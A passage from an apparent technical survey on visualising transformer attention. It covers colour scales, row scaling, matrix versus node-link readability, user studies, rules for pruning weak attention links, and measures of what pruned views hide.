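All the visualisations described so far show one input at a time, so they can't show whether a head behaves the same way on other sentences. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pools about 200 sentences in one scatterplot per head. Each token appears as two points, one for its query and one for its key, so each plot has about 10,000 points. A projection method reduces the 64-dimensional vectors to two or three dimensions, aiming to place queries close to the keys they attend to.

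Two adjustments help without changing any attention weight. The first adds the same vector v to every key, so the team can move the cloud of keys onto the cloud of queries. This adds q · v to every score of a query q, which leaves its weights the same. The second multiplies all queries by a number c and divides all keys by c, which leaves every dot product unchanged. The team chooses c so that distance tracks the dot product as closely as possible, emphasising nearby pairs. After these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that a shorter distance always goes with a larger dot product.

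Some heads have distinctive shapes in these plots. A spiral in BERT's third layer, for example, came from a head in which each word attends to the next. HeadVis, which the Transformer Circuits Thread published in 2026, also helps researchers work out what a head does.

Distance in such a plot, however, represents the score, not the weight. The softmax compares keys within one sentence, while the plot mixes keys from 200 sentences. A query may lie next to a key it could never attend to because that key is from another sentence, and even a close key in the right sentence gets little weight if several others in that sentence are closer. The projection adds further distortion. One researcher the team interviewed asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The tool covers only self-attention, and the team expects cross-attention to need changes to the two adjustments. To see the weights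 themselves, the user has to click on a point and open a line view of its sentence.

### Linear and logarithmic scales

A heatmap with a cell for every weight can still hide small weights. A greyscale image usually has 256 shades, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a linear scale multiplies each weight by 255 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Any weight below about 0.002 (0.5/255) is therefore drawn in black, as if it were zero. This hardly matters for a sentence of twenty words. But if one word of an article has a weight of 0.60 and 400 others have 0.001 each, the heatmap row shows one bright cell on black and hides 40 per cent of the weight. A row with its weight spread evenly over 600 words would be completely black.

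Small weights are harder to show with line width, which Seq2Seq-Vis and NMTVis use. A line that is 5 pixels wide at a weight of 1 is a quarter of a pixel wide at 0.05. Drawing software usually approximates this with a whole pixel at about a quarter of the intensity, so the line looks faint rather than narrow. Software that enforces a minimum width of one pixel makes every weight up to 0.20 look the same.

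A logarithmic scale gives weak weights more of the range. One that runs from 0.001 to 1 sets the shade to

255 × (1 + log₁₀(weight) / 3)

and draws anything smaller as black. The table uses Bahdanau's convention, in which higher numbers are brighter.

| Weight | Line width, linear | Shade, linear | Shade, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 pixels | 204 | 247 |
| 0.4 | 2 pixels | 102 | 221 |
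| 0.05 | 0.25 pixels | 13 | 144 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 pixels | 3 | 85 |
| 0.002 | 0.01 pixels | 1 | 26 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 pixels | 0 | 0 |

On the logarithmic scale, equal steps in brightness stand for equal ratios between weights. Within a row, they also stand for equal differences between the scores before the softmax, because the natural logarithm of the ratio of two weights equals the difference between their scores. A logarithmic heatmap is therefore useful for seeing how the model ranked the weaker words, but it is a poor guide to how much of the weight each word received. A word with 5 per cent of the weight gets more than half the full brightness, and 0.8 looks much like 0.4. The linear scale is better for seeing where most of the weight went. Either heatmap needs a legend that gives actual weights.

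### One scale for the matrix or one for each row

The program also needs a rule for which weight gets the brightest shade. It can reserve white for a weight of 1, give it to the largest weight in the matrix, or divide each row by its own largest weight so that every row contains a white cell. The last option makes faint rows legible, but it removes the most obvious sign that their weights are all small.

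Suppose the source is a 100-word paragraph. In a sharp row, one word has 0.90 of the weight and the other 99 share 0.10. In a diffuse row, one word has 0.20 and the other 99 share 0.80.

| | Weight of top word | Weight of each other word | Shades on a scale from 0 to 1 | Shades with row scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp row | 0.90 | 0.0010 | 230 and 0 | 255 and 0 |
| Diffuse row | 0.20 | 0.0081 | 51 and 2 | 255 and 10 |

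With row scaling, both rows show one white cell on a black or nearly black background. The diffuse row therefore looks as concentrated as the sharp one, even though four fifths of its weight lies in the background cells.

A reader could in principle undo the row scaling. The original weights sum to 1, so if the scaled values in a row add up to S, the largest weight was 1/S. In the diffuse row, S is 1 + 99 × 0.0404, or about 5, so the largest weight was 0.20. But no one will add up a hundred nearly black cells by eye. Row scaling still shows which source word got the largest weight, and can mislead only readers who want to know how concentrated the attention was. Printing each row's largest weight beside it would remove most of this risk.

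Using one colour scale for the whole matrix makes its rows comparable. Comparing two matrices also requires the same scale for both, usually from 0 to 1. By default, the plotting library Matplotlib stretches the colours from the smallest value in each matrix to the largest, so the brightest cell may stand for 0.95 in one picture and 0.30 in the next.

Rescaling is still common. *A foundation for systematic analysis of transformers and RNNs for tractography* (2026), on models that trace nerve fibres in brain scans, displays attention as matrices, in BertViz and as colours along the fibres. It rescales the weights in all three to make them easier to interpret. AttentionViz rescales the remaining weights when a user hides a token. If a row gives 0.90 to the first token and 0.06 and 0.04 to two others, hiding the first changes the others to 0.60 and 0.40.

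### Matrices against node-link diagrams

In *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) report a controlled experiment comparing matrices with node-link diagrams, which draw connections as lines between points. Participants performed seven tasks on random graphs with 20, 50 or 100 nodes and densities from 0.2 to 0.6, where density is roughly the share of possible connections that exist. Node-link diagrams were better for questions about connections in small, sparse graphs, while matrices were better for every task in large, dense ones.

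Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, obtained a different result with a sparse graph. They showed 557 online participants a network of cooking ingredients, with 258 nodes and 1,090 links, in one of the two displays, and set 14 kinds of task with interactive controls. Participants with the node-link diagram were more accurate on five of the ten tasks about connections and less accurate on two. The diagram had a large advantage for judging whether two given nodes were connected. The matrix was better for finding all the neighbours that two nodes shared, perhaps because participants could scan two rows for columns marked in both.

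Attention views can be dense or sparse, depending on how many links they draw. Okoe and colleagues compute density as the number of links divided by the square of the number of nodes, which gives 0.016 for their ingredient network. A complete view of thirty source and thirty output words has 900 links and 60 nodes, for a density of 0.25, within the range where Ghoniem and colleagues found matrices increasingly useful. Keeping only one line per output word lowers the density to 0.008, closer to that of the ingredient network. This suggests using a heatmap for complete views and lines for heavily reduced ones.

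The comparison is loose. In most of these tasks a link was either present or absent, while an attention picture also has to show its weight. The diagrams placed nodes freely in two dimensions, while words have to stay in order. Some tasks also required following a path over several links, and a drawing of a single cross-attention head has no such paths. The closest evidence on weights comes from an experiment by Alper and colleagues, summarised by Okoe and colleagues, in which matrices were better for comparing weighted graphs.

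### Do readable drawings tend to be faithful?

Nguyen and Eades expected readability and faithfulness to conflict, especially with large data. In *Readability vs. Faithfulness*, a EuroVis workshop paper, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the relationship in 627 graphs with 10 to 400 nodes. They drew each graph with one layout method and computed 11 measures of readability, such as the number of edge crossings. They measured faithfulness by comparing the two-dimensional drawing with a layout of the same graph in enough dimensions to keep 99 per cent of the variation in its distances.

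Most of the readability measures rose with at least some of the faithfulness measures, and they fell into four groups:

- Five measures, mostly about even spacing and clear crossing angles, went with preserving the overall structure. The best of them had an average correlation of about 0.62.
- Four measures, including few crossings, went with keeping neighbours together, with correlations of up to 0.80.
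- A drawing area close to a square went with lower faithfulness on every measure.
- Aligning links with the horizontal and vertical axes made almost no difference, with correlations below 0.1.

This is some evidence against a general conflict, but it doesn't show that making a drawing more readable makes it more faithful. Each graph had only one drawing, and a graph that fits easily into two dimensions will tend to score well on both. When Jung and colleagues checked whether graph size and density changed the correlations, only a minority persisted. No people took part, so "readable" means a good score on a formula. The results also transfer poorly to attention pictures, because sentence order fixes the word positions and the main risk comes from colours and widths, which none of the measures cover.

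### User studies of attention displays

Belinkov and Glass (2018) found in their survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, that researchers seldom tested visualisations on people and mostly relied on examples. Later studies have mainly asked people which visualisations they like.

Dong and colleagues asked 61 students to rate four displays of attention between a question and a long paragraph on a scale from 1 to 5. The fourth, their own design, compresses the paragraph into a single row of coloured rectangles, draws only links above a threshold of 0.5, and shows the full text alongside.

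| Mean rating | Coloured text | Matrix heatmap | Connecting lines | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 2.74 | 2.09 | 3.39 | 3.88 |
| Overview | 2.30 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 4.09 |
| Alignment | 1.57 | 1.28 | 2.93 | 3.26 |

The team had argued beforehand that a matrix heatmap shows alignment well but gives no overview. The students' ratings suggest the opposite on both points. The wording may partly explain this, since the "alignment" question asked how well the visual cues mimicked the model's judgement, which students could not check. The team also reports more than 120 degrees of freedom for all three t-tests, which is an error because two groups of 61 allow at most 120. I trust the finding that the heatmap is hard to read for long texts, which fits the arithmetic above, more than the exact ranking.

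Experts' preferences were no clearer as a guide to accuracy. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles with the help of a Transformer classifier. The display marked attention in the abstract by background colour, text darkness or a bar under each word, and a control version showed plain text. The experts rated the highlighted words at most around 3 out of 5, but rated the model's predicted probability above 4. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. Background colour also had the lowest score for mental demand (37.2, against 48.5 for bars and 46.1 for plain text), but frustration was lowest with plain text.

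Carvallo and colleagues see their result as contradicting the standard advice to use bars, which is based on how precisely people read lengths. But the experts rated how helpful the highlights were and did not judge the size of the weights, so they may have read the bars more accurately and still disliked them. Five people are also too few to establish a preference. In a similarly tentative pilot, *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a display of attention during image generation on eight people with relevant backgrounds. Most of them correctly identified four phases in one example, and several combined the timeline with the spatial maps.

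The best evidence on how people read coloured text comes from Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 2022). They showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences, with a random strength of red behind every word, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Because the colours were random, any consistent effect of the words themselves on the 7,500 ratings had to come from the readers.

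Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences, higher for words with strong positive or negative feeling, and rose gradually during the session. A word's rank within its sentence also affected its rating, so people were partly judging each word against its neighbours. Some people treated a very light colour as no colour. A second study with 25 German speakers confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time, but not of rank.

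These errors can add to those of the drawing. Summing the weights of word pieces already favours long, rare words, and colouring the words also gives long ones a larger patch. Readers who compare words within a sentence will easily be misled by row scaling, and readers who see pale colour as no colour will miss weights well above 0.002, the smallest the greyscale can show.

In a third study, with 60 participants and 9,000 ratings, Schuff and colleagues found that bars, which Carvallo's experts liked least, removed the measurable error caused by word length. They also found that adjusting the colours to offset predicted misreadings reduced the drift over time. A tool could keep the background colour and print the exact weight when the reader points at a word, but neither study tested this combination.

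## Rules for hiding weak connections

Designers often prune a crowded line view, which means leaving weak connections out of the drawing while the model itself stays unchanged. Pruning needs a rule for which connections count as weak, and two reasonable rules can turn the same attention row into very different pictures. The simplest measure of what a rule costs is the hidden mass, the sum of the weights in a row that the view doesn't draw. (Some models learn to give many words a weight of exactly zero, and leaving out those lines costs nothing.)

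### The quartile rule in Seq2Seq-Vis

The attention view of Seq2Seq-Vis draws lines between source words and output words. To reduce clutter, Strobelt and colleagues omit the lines that, at each output step, "fall into the lower quartile of the attention probability distribution".

That phrase could describe either of two rules:

- The count rule hides the weakest quarter of the lines in a row.
- The mass rule hides as many of the weakest lines as it can without hiding more than a quarter of the row's weight.

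For example, a row over eight source words might have the weights 0.62, 0.14, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The count rule hides a quarter of the lines, here the two weakest, which leaves six visible and gives a hidden mass of 0.04. The mass rule adds up the weights from the weakest end, giving 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.24. The next weight would bring the total to 0.38, so the rule stops at six hidden lines, which leaves two visible and gives a hidden mass of 0.24.

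"Quartile" normally refers to a quarter of the items, which favours the count rule. But the items here are probabilities, so it could well mean a quarter of the total probability. The mass rule also fits the purpose of hiding lines better. With thirty words on each side, the count rule hides seven lines per output word and leaves 690 of the 900. If the hidden lines are spread evenly over the source words, about 111,000 of the 189,225 crossings remain. The mass rule would leave only 60 lines if each output word kept two. The wording is ambiguous, so readers should check the source code of Seq2Seq-Vis before drawing a conclusion from a missing line.

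The weakest quarter of the lines can't hold more than a quarter of the weight, because their average weight can't exceed the average of the whole row. The hidden mass is therefore never above 0.25 under either rule, and the mass rule always hides at least as many lines as the count rule.

The two rules differ more in how strong a hidden line can be. The mass rule hides a weight of 0.24 if another word has 0.76. The count rule keeps six lines in a row of eight, each at least as strong as any hidden one, so a hidden line can have at most a seventh of the row's total weight, or 0.14. In a row of twenty, the rule keeps fifteen lines and the limit is a sixteenth, or 0.06.

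On a row of eight equal weights of 0.125, both rules hide two lines and 0.25 of the weight. Since the weights are tied, which two lines disappear depends on the program's sorting routine, perhaps on word order, yet the picture suggests that the model ignored those two words. A program may instead compare each weight with the quartile value, which here is also 0.125. Hiding weights below that value removes no lines, while hiding weights at or below it removes all eight. Real weights are rarely exactly equal, but near ties cause similar trouble. A weight that drops from 0.1251 to 0.1249 can lose its line, so a tiny change in the data can visibly change the picture.

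Because the rule works row by row, it keeps output words connected but can leave source words with no lines. Suppose that in each of ten rows, the same six source words have a weight of about 0.127 and the other two have 0.12. Both rules hide the connections to those two words in every row, even though each has a coverage of 1.20, nearly as much as the others. Users of NMTVis might take an unconnected source word for an untranslated one, and a translator who did so here would be badly misled.

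### Fixed thresholds and fixed numbers of lines

A fixed threshold hides every weight below a set value, so a missing line means the same thing everywhere in the picture. If the threshold is 0.1, every undrawn weight is below 0.1, in every row and every sentence. Neither quartile rule guarantees this. The mass rule may hide a weight of 0.24 in one row and draw one of 0.01 in the next.

The disadvantage is that a threshold can hide any share of a row's attention, even all of it. On the row above, a threshold of 0.1 keeps 0.62 and 0.14 and hides the other 0.24, as the mass rule does. It also draws all eight lines of the equal row. But if attention is uniform over 20 words, each weight is 0.05 and the threshold hides the whole row. In general, a threshold t draws at most 1/t lines per row, and it hides a uniform row completely if the input has more than 1/t words.

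The average weight in a row is 1 divided by the number of words, so a threshold tuned on short sentences becomes stricter as inputs grow. A threshold of 0.1 equals the average weight in a ten-word sentence but is forty times the average in a 400-word article. To adjust for length, a developer could set the threshold as a multiple of the average, but the weight below which lines are hidden would then differ between sentences of different lengths.

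Keeping only the k strongest lines in each row limits clutter by fixing the number of lines. With k = 3, a 60-word summary of a 400-word article has 180 lines instead of 24,000. Every output word keeps its strongest connection, however diffuse its row is. The rule therefore works well for finding the source words with the largest weights, but poorly for judging how concentrated the attention was. The sharp row of eight has a hidden mass of 0.16, while a uniform row over 20 words has one of 0.85. The reader sees three lines in both cases, though their width or opacity may show the difference if the tool hasn't rescaled them. For the uniform row, the choice of the three lines is again arbitrary.

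The mass rule does the reverse, keeping two lines for the sharp row and fifteen for the uniform row over 20 words, so readers can judge the spread of attention by counting lines. But it clutters the display when attention is diffuse, drawing 300 lines for a uniform row over 400 words.

### Control by the reader

A tool can also let the reader decide what to hide. *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020) presents an interactive view of self-attention, with curves drawn between two copies of the same sentence. Pointing at a token leaves only the attention to or from that token, and clicking freezes the selection. According to its software page, *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann), the tool handles only single sequences, so it can't show the cross-attention of a translation, though the same controls would work there.

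Another control hides special tokens, such as the markers that some models place at the start and end of a text. These tokens often receive very high attention but do little, so this control removes strong connections to make weaker ones visible. It then rescales the remaining weights, as AttentionViz does when a user hides a token. This makes subtle patterns easier to see, but the reader can't tell how much attention the hidden tokens received.

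With a slider for the threshold, a reader could recover every weight in the row, up to the fineness of the slider's steps, because each line disappears when the threshold passes its weight. The slider's full range is therefore information-faithful, even though no single setting is. A screenshot shows only one setting and needs a caption stating it. A slider also makes it easy to keep adjusting until the picture looks right, which selects for plausibility much as choosing a layer by its looks does. If the slider controlled the hidden mass instead of the threshold, it would need less readjustment between short and long inputs, because a setting of 0.25 would hide at most 0.25 of the attention mass in both.

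One of the *exBERT* case studies shows that attention views can look alike even when the model's predictions differ. Hoover and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 a sentence in which a man visited a nurse and told "him" to attend to his patients. Just before the pronoun, the model gave "her" a probability of 90 per cent and "him" 6 per cent. With "doctor" in place of "nurse", "him" rose to 68 per cent and "her" fell to 18. Yet the attention patterns in the last three layers looked essentially the same. The vectors behind the weights may have changed while the weights did not, or the weights may have changed too slightly to see. Readers can't tell which from the lines alone, and hiding faint lines would remove some of the evidence for the second explanation.

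### The disparity filter

Researchers faced the same problem in large networks whose link weights differ by several orders of magnitude. In a network of flights, for example, one cut-off on passenger numbers could delete every route from a small airport. In *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009) proposed the disparity filter, which compares each link with the other links of the same node.

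The filter starts from a node with n links whose weights, expressed as shares, sum to 1. It asks how likely a share of at least p would be if chance had divided the total. Picture a stick of length 1, broken at n − 1 random points into n pieces. The leftmost piece has a length of at least p only if all n − 1 breaks fall to the right of p, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. By symmetry, the same probability applies to every piece. Written as Serrano and colleagues do, with an integral over the density of a piece's length, the formula is

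α = 1 − (n − 1) ∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻² dx = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The filter keeps the link if α is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. Attention weights already sum to 1 in each row, so the formula can use them directly.

In the sharp row of eight words, the weight of 0.62 has an α of 0.38⁷, or about 0.001, so the filter keeps its line. The next largest weight, 0.14, has an α of 0.86⁷, or about 0.35, so the filter hides its line and those of all the smaller weights, which together hold 0.38 of the row's weight. If all eight weights are equal, each has an α of 0.39 and the filter hides the whole row. It hides a uniform row of any length, because α never falls below about 0.37.

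Solving the formula for p gives the smallest weight that survives at the 0.05 level:

| Words in the row | Smallest weight kept | Multiple of the average share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 0.0075 | 3.0 |

For attention rows, the disparity filter keeps weights that are at least roughly three times the average. This adapts well to long inputs, where a fixed threshold of 0.1 would hide a word with twenty times the average share. But the filter is severe in short sentences. In an eight-word sentence, a word needs more than a third of the weight to be kept.

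An empty row is also easier to interpret than under a fixed threshold. It means that no word stood out from the others, not that the model attended to nothing. A line that remains visible does not establish that the connection is important to the model's output. The random stick is only a reference point, since softmax weights need not be distributed like its pieces. Even if they were, 5 per cent of them would pass by chance, or about twenty lines in a 400-word row.

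In its original form, the filter tests each link from both ends and keeps it if either test succeeds. Applied to attention, this would help the source words that row-by-row rules neglect. Suppose a source word receives 0.04 from one output word and 0.001 from each of nineteen others. The first connection supplies 68 per cent of the source word's coverage of 0.059, so it easily passes the test from the source word's side. In a sentence of twenty words, it would fail the test from the output word's side. Readers need to know when a drawing uses both tests, because a line might then mean either that the source word is important for the output word or that the output word is the source word's main destination.

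The table compares the rules on four attention rows. In the long row, one word has a weight of 0.60 and each of 400 others has a weight of 0.001. Each cell shows the number of lines drawn, then the total weight of the hidden connections.

| Rule | Sharp row of 8 | 8 equal weights | 20 equal weights | Long row of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count rule, a quarter | 6; 0.04 | 6; 0.25 | 15; 0.25 | 301; 0.10 |
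| Mass rule, a quarter | 2; 0.24 | 6; 0.25 | 15; 0.25 | 151; 0.25 |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 2; 0.24 | 8; 0 | 0; 1.00 | 1; 0.40 |
| Three strongest | 3; 0.16 | 3; 0.63 | 3; 0.85 | 3; 0.40 |
| Disparity filter, 0.05 | 1; 0.38 | 0; 1.00 | 0; 1.00 | 1; 0.40 |

In the long row, the mass rule draws 150 of the 400 identical weak connections and hides the other 250. This is no more informative than drawing none of them. Showing only the one strong line, with a note that 0.40 of the weight is spread evenly over 400 words, would be more readable and more faithful.

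### Statistical filtering in vision transformers

Some researchers hope that removing weak weights will make the picture more faithful to what the model used, as well as tidier. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) tested such a filter on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like words. The model then classifies the image using an extra summary token that gathers information from all the patches.

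Their starting point is attention rollout, a method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the summary token. Plain rollout averages the heads in each layer first. Ayyar and colleagues keep the 12 heads apart, multiply through the 12 layers for each head, and then filter each head's resulting map. Any value of at least

mean + K × standard deviation

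becomes 1 and any other value becomes 0. The final map is a weighted sum of the heads, where each head's weight is the largest value in its map before filtering.

This rule hides weak values and also erases the differences among strong ones. Applied to the sharp row of eight with K = 1, it would keep only the weight of 0.62, since the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.19. The rule works poorly on nearly flat rows, where it exaggerates trivial differences. If four weights are 0.13 and four are 0.12, the standard deviation is only 0.005. With K = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.1275, so the first four become 1 and the others 0. Weighting the heads by their largest values reduces a flat head's influence on the final map, but doesn't restore the true differences within that head.

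The team scored the maps against people's viewing behaviour and against the model. MexCulture, a collection of photographs of Mexican buildings, includes recorded eye movements for 284 images. The team also used 1,000 images from SALICON, a collection of everyday scenes over which people moved a mouse pointer as a substitute for gaze. To test the maps against the model, the team removed pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. They also did the reverse, adding pixels to an empty image.

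| | MexCulture, plain rollout | MexCulture, filtered | SALICON, plain rollout | SALICON, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human viewing (higher is better) | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.603 |
| Adding pixels (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Removing pixels (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.323 |

The filtered maps match human viewing somewhat better in both collections. In tests on the model, filtering gives a small gain for MexCulture and almost none for SALICON. A second version, which also multiplies the attention by gradients for the predicted class, does better and lowers the MexCulture removal score to 0.282. That improvement comes from the extra information about the output rather than from hiding weak values.

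Ayyar and colleagues argue that agreement with human viewing should take precedence, because people have to interpret the maps. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, however, that agreement measures only plausibility. Only the pixel tests provide evidence about faithfulness to the computation, and the gains on those tests are small. The comparison with plain rollout doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the new method also weights the heads differently instead of averaging them.

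A further experiment on MexCulture is more informative about filtering itself, because the team varied only K, from −0.5 to 2. Most scores were best with K between 0.5 and 1 and got worse outside that range. Lenient filtering let in noise, while strict filtering removed values that still carried useful information. This gives some support for moderate pruning, but the best K may well differ for cross-attention in translation, which the experiment didn't cover.

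### Rescaling what remains

After pruning, a tool can leave the remaining weights as they are or rescale them to add up to 1 again. Rescaling multiplies each remaining weight by 1/(1 − hidden mass). In the sharp row, the mass rule leaves 0.62 and 0.14, which rescaling turns into 0.82 and 0.18. This preserves their ratio but shows both weights as larger than they are in the model.

Under either quartile rule, the rescaling factor is at most 1/0.75, or 1.33. Other rules have no such limit. If a tool keeps the three strongest lines of a uniform row over 20 words and rescales, each weight of 0.05 becomes 0.33. If it applies a threshold of 0.1 to the long row in the table and rescales, the weight of 0.60 becomes 1.00, as though the model had attended to nothing else. If a rule hides every line, the row cannot be rescaled because the remaining weights sum to zero. Each row also gets its own factor,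 so weights are no longer comparable between rows, as with row scaling in a heatmap.

The disparity filter, thresholds and top-k rules only decide which links to keep, so none of them requires rescaling the remaining weights. Strobelt and colleagues don't mention rescaling in describing the attention view, so the widths in Seq2Seq-Vis may show either original or rescaled weights. Keeping the original weights and printing the total hidden weight beside each output word would take little space, and would also show that attention is diffuse when a row is empty.

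### What pruning does to strong and weak evidence

The analyst ruled out attention as the cause of the missing "dark" because the line to "dunkel" was thick, showing a strong connection. In *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS*, a shorter account of the tool, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) call this step a graphical test for attention error, meaning attention on the wrong word.

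Pruning does not harm this step, because it removes only weak lines. Even if the tool rescales the weights, the quartile rule limits the exaggeration, so a line drawn at 0.80 represents a weight of at least 0.60. The picture therefore supports the claim about the weight, though the weight may not reflect what the model used.

The test is less reliable when a line is missing. If there had been no line to "dunkel", the analyst might have blamed attention. The German sentence has 14 tokens, counting punctuation. Under the count rule, a missing line would mean that "dunkel" had at most a twelfth of the weight, or 0.08, which would be fairly good evidence that attention was focused elsewhere. Under the mass rule, "dunkel" could have had nearly a quarter of the weight and still have had no line.

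Another use case for the tool also relies mainly on strong lines. Strobelt and colleagues use a small model that converts written dates to a numeric format, and compare its attention for "March 21, 2000" and "May 21, 2000". When the model produces the month, attention concentrates on "r" and "c" in the first date and on "y" in the second, which are letters that distinguish the two months. The internal states support this interpretation, because after the model has read "Ma", the most similar states from the training data come from March and May in almost equal numbers. A pruned view shows where attention concentrated, but it can't establish that the model gave no attention to the "M" or the "a".

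Weak lines mattered much more in a German-to-English example, from a model trained on almost four million sentence pairs. The German sentence has its subject, "er" (he), near the beginning of a clause and its verb, "gesprochen" (spoken), at the end, whereas English needs the verb straight after the subject. When the model produces "he", its attention goes mainly to "er", but weaker lines also connect "he" to following words such as "von" and to the distant "gesprochen". Strobelt and colleagues take these weaker lines as a sign that the model is already using information about the verb. They find supporting evidence in the decoder, whose states for "he" and "spoke" lie close together. Training examples with states similar to the one at "he" also often continue with a form of "sprechen" (to speak).

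Suppose the weights for "he" were those of the sharp row, with 0.62 on "er", 0.14 on "von" and 0.08 on "gesprochen". The count rule and a rule that keeps the three strongest connections would both keep the line to "gesprochen". The mass rule, a threshold of 0.1 and the disparity filter would all remove it. The analyst would then see an ordinary link from "he" to "er", perhaps with a branch to "von", and would have little reason to look at the decoder states.

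All these rules rank connections by weight, but a weak connection can be interesting for other reasons, such as the distance it spans. A designer could hide weak connections in the overview and show all of a word's connections when the reader points at it. However, only readers who thought to point at "he" would then see the line to "gesprochen".

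## Measuring what a pruned view leaves out

A designer who hides weak connections can use several measures of what the view leaves out. The easiest needs only the saved weights, and the most demanding requires rerunning the model without the hidden connections. These measures can give different results, so the choice depends on what readers will use the picture for.

### Hidden mass, row by row

A row's hidden mass is 1 minus the sum of the drawn weights, using the original weights even if the picture shows rescaled ones. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves that this number also measures how much rescaling distorts the row. When only the k largest weights are kept and rescaled, the total variation distance between the new row and the full row equals the hidden mass. This distance is half the sum of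 the absolute differences between the two rows' weights.

In the sharp row of eight words, the mass rule with rescaling adds a total of 0.24 to the two drawn weights and takes 0.24 from the six hidden ones. The absolute differences add up to 0.48. Half of that, 0.24, is the largest possible error in the share of attention that the rescaled picture shows for any group of words.

A mean over all rows can conceal a bad one. If a view hides 0.05 of the attention in each of nineteen rows and 0.90 in the twentieth, the mean is only 0.09, but a reader interested in the twentieth output word sees only a tenth of its attention. For a single sentence, it is enough to report the median and maximum hidden mass, and the output word with the maximum. For a collection of sentences, percentiles are more useful.

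Tzachristas and colleagues measured hidden mass in BERT after keeping only the 16 largest weights in each row. The last column gives the average number of weights per row needed to keep hidden mass at or below 0.05.

| Tokens in the text | Mean hidden mass | 95th percentile | Weights needed to hide at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.160 | 0.568 | 35 |
| 256 | 0.208 | 0.700 | 64 |
| 512 | 0.263 | 0.797 | 124 |

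At 512 tokens, the pruned view left out about 80 per cent or more of the attention weight in one row in twenty, three times the mean share. Keeping the omitted weight below 5 per cent in every row would take about 64,000 lines for an average head, too many to be legible.

Heads also differ greatly in how many words hold most of their weight. On paragraphs of about 15 tokens, the first head in BERT's first layer needed almost every word to reach 99 per cent of the weight, while the first head in the third layer needed 1.14 words on average. *Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. On texts averaging 2,300 tokens, the 256 largest weights held 95 per cent of the attention in almost all heads, but attention in the first layer was spread much more evenly.

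Averaging can therefore make the hidden mass look small even when the picture leaves out nearly all of one head's weight. Suppose seven heads each put 0.98 of their weight on "cat", and an eighth puts 0.90 on "black" and 0.05 on "cat". If the picture shows only the averaged line to "cat", the hidden mass is 0.14 in the averaged row but 0.95 in the eighth head.

One such head can matter a great deal. *Lost in a Few Heads* (2026) examines a language model that saves time on long texts by reading only selected blocks. Most of the resulting loss came from three heads, in layers 9, 16 and 22. Restoring full attention in those three recovered more of the loss than restoring it in all the others together. One of the three attended to the passage that held the answer, but the selection rule left that passage out. A picture made from several heads should therefore report hidden mass for each head,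 or at least for the worst one.

Hidden mass also doesn't show how the hidden weight was distributed. A value of 0.24 could come from one word with a weight of 0.24 or from 240 words with 0.001 each. Reporting the largest hidden weight distinguishes the two cases and adds only one number.

### The error in the context vector

The effect of hiding a word also depends on its value vector. Let m be the hidden mass of a row, c_K the weighted mean of the value vectors that the picture keeps, and c_D the weighted mean of those it drops. Each mean uses the row's own weights, rescaled to sum to 1 within its group. Then:

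- full context vector: c = (1 − m) c_K + m c_D
- context vector from the kept words, rescaled: c_K
- error: c − c_K = m (c_D − c_K)

The error is the total weight of the hidden words multiplied by the difference between the mean value vectors of the hidden and drawn words. If the two means are equal, the error is zero, however much weight the hidden words hold.

Suppose the vectors have only one entry, with m = 0.24, c_K = 1.0 and c_D = −1.5. The true value is 0.76 × 1.0 + 0.24 × (−1.5) = 0.40. The kept words alone give 1.0, which is 2.5 times the true value, even though the view hides only 24% of the attention.

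*SpargeAttention2* (2026) splits this error into a part from the hidden words and a part from rescaling. The hidden words account for 0.24 × (−1.5) = −0.36. Rescaling raises the contribution of the drawn words from 0.76 to 1.00, which adds −0.24 and brings the total error to −0.60. Without rescaling, the result would have been 0.76, which is closer to the true value. If c_D had also been 1.0, the two parts would have been 0.24 and −0.24 and cancelled out. Rescaling therefore helps when the hidden words resemble the drawn ones, but can increase the error when they don't.

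Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, constructs a case in which two views with the same hidden mass have very different errors. Four words have these weights and one-entry values:

| Word | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

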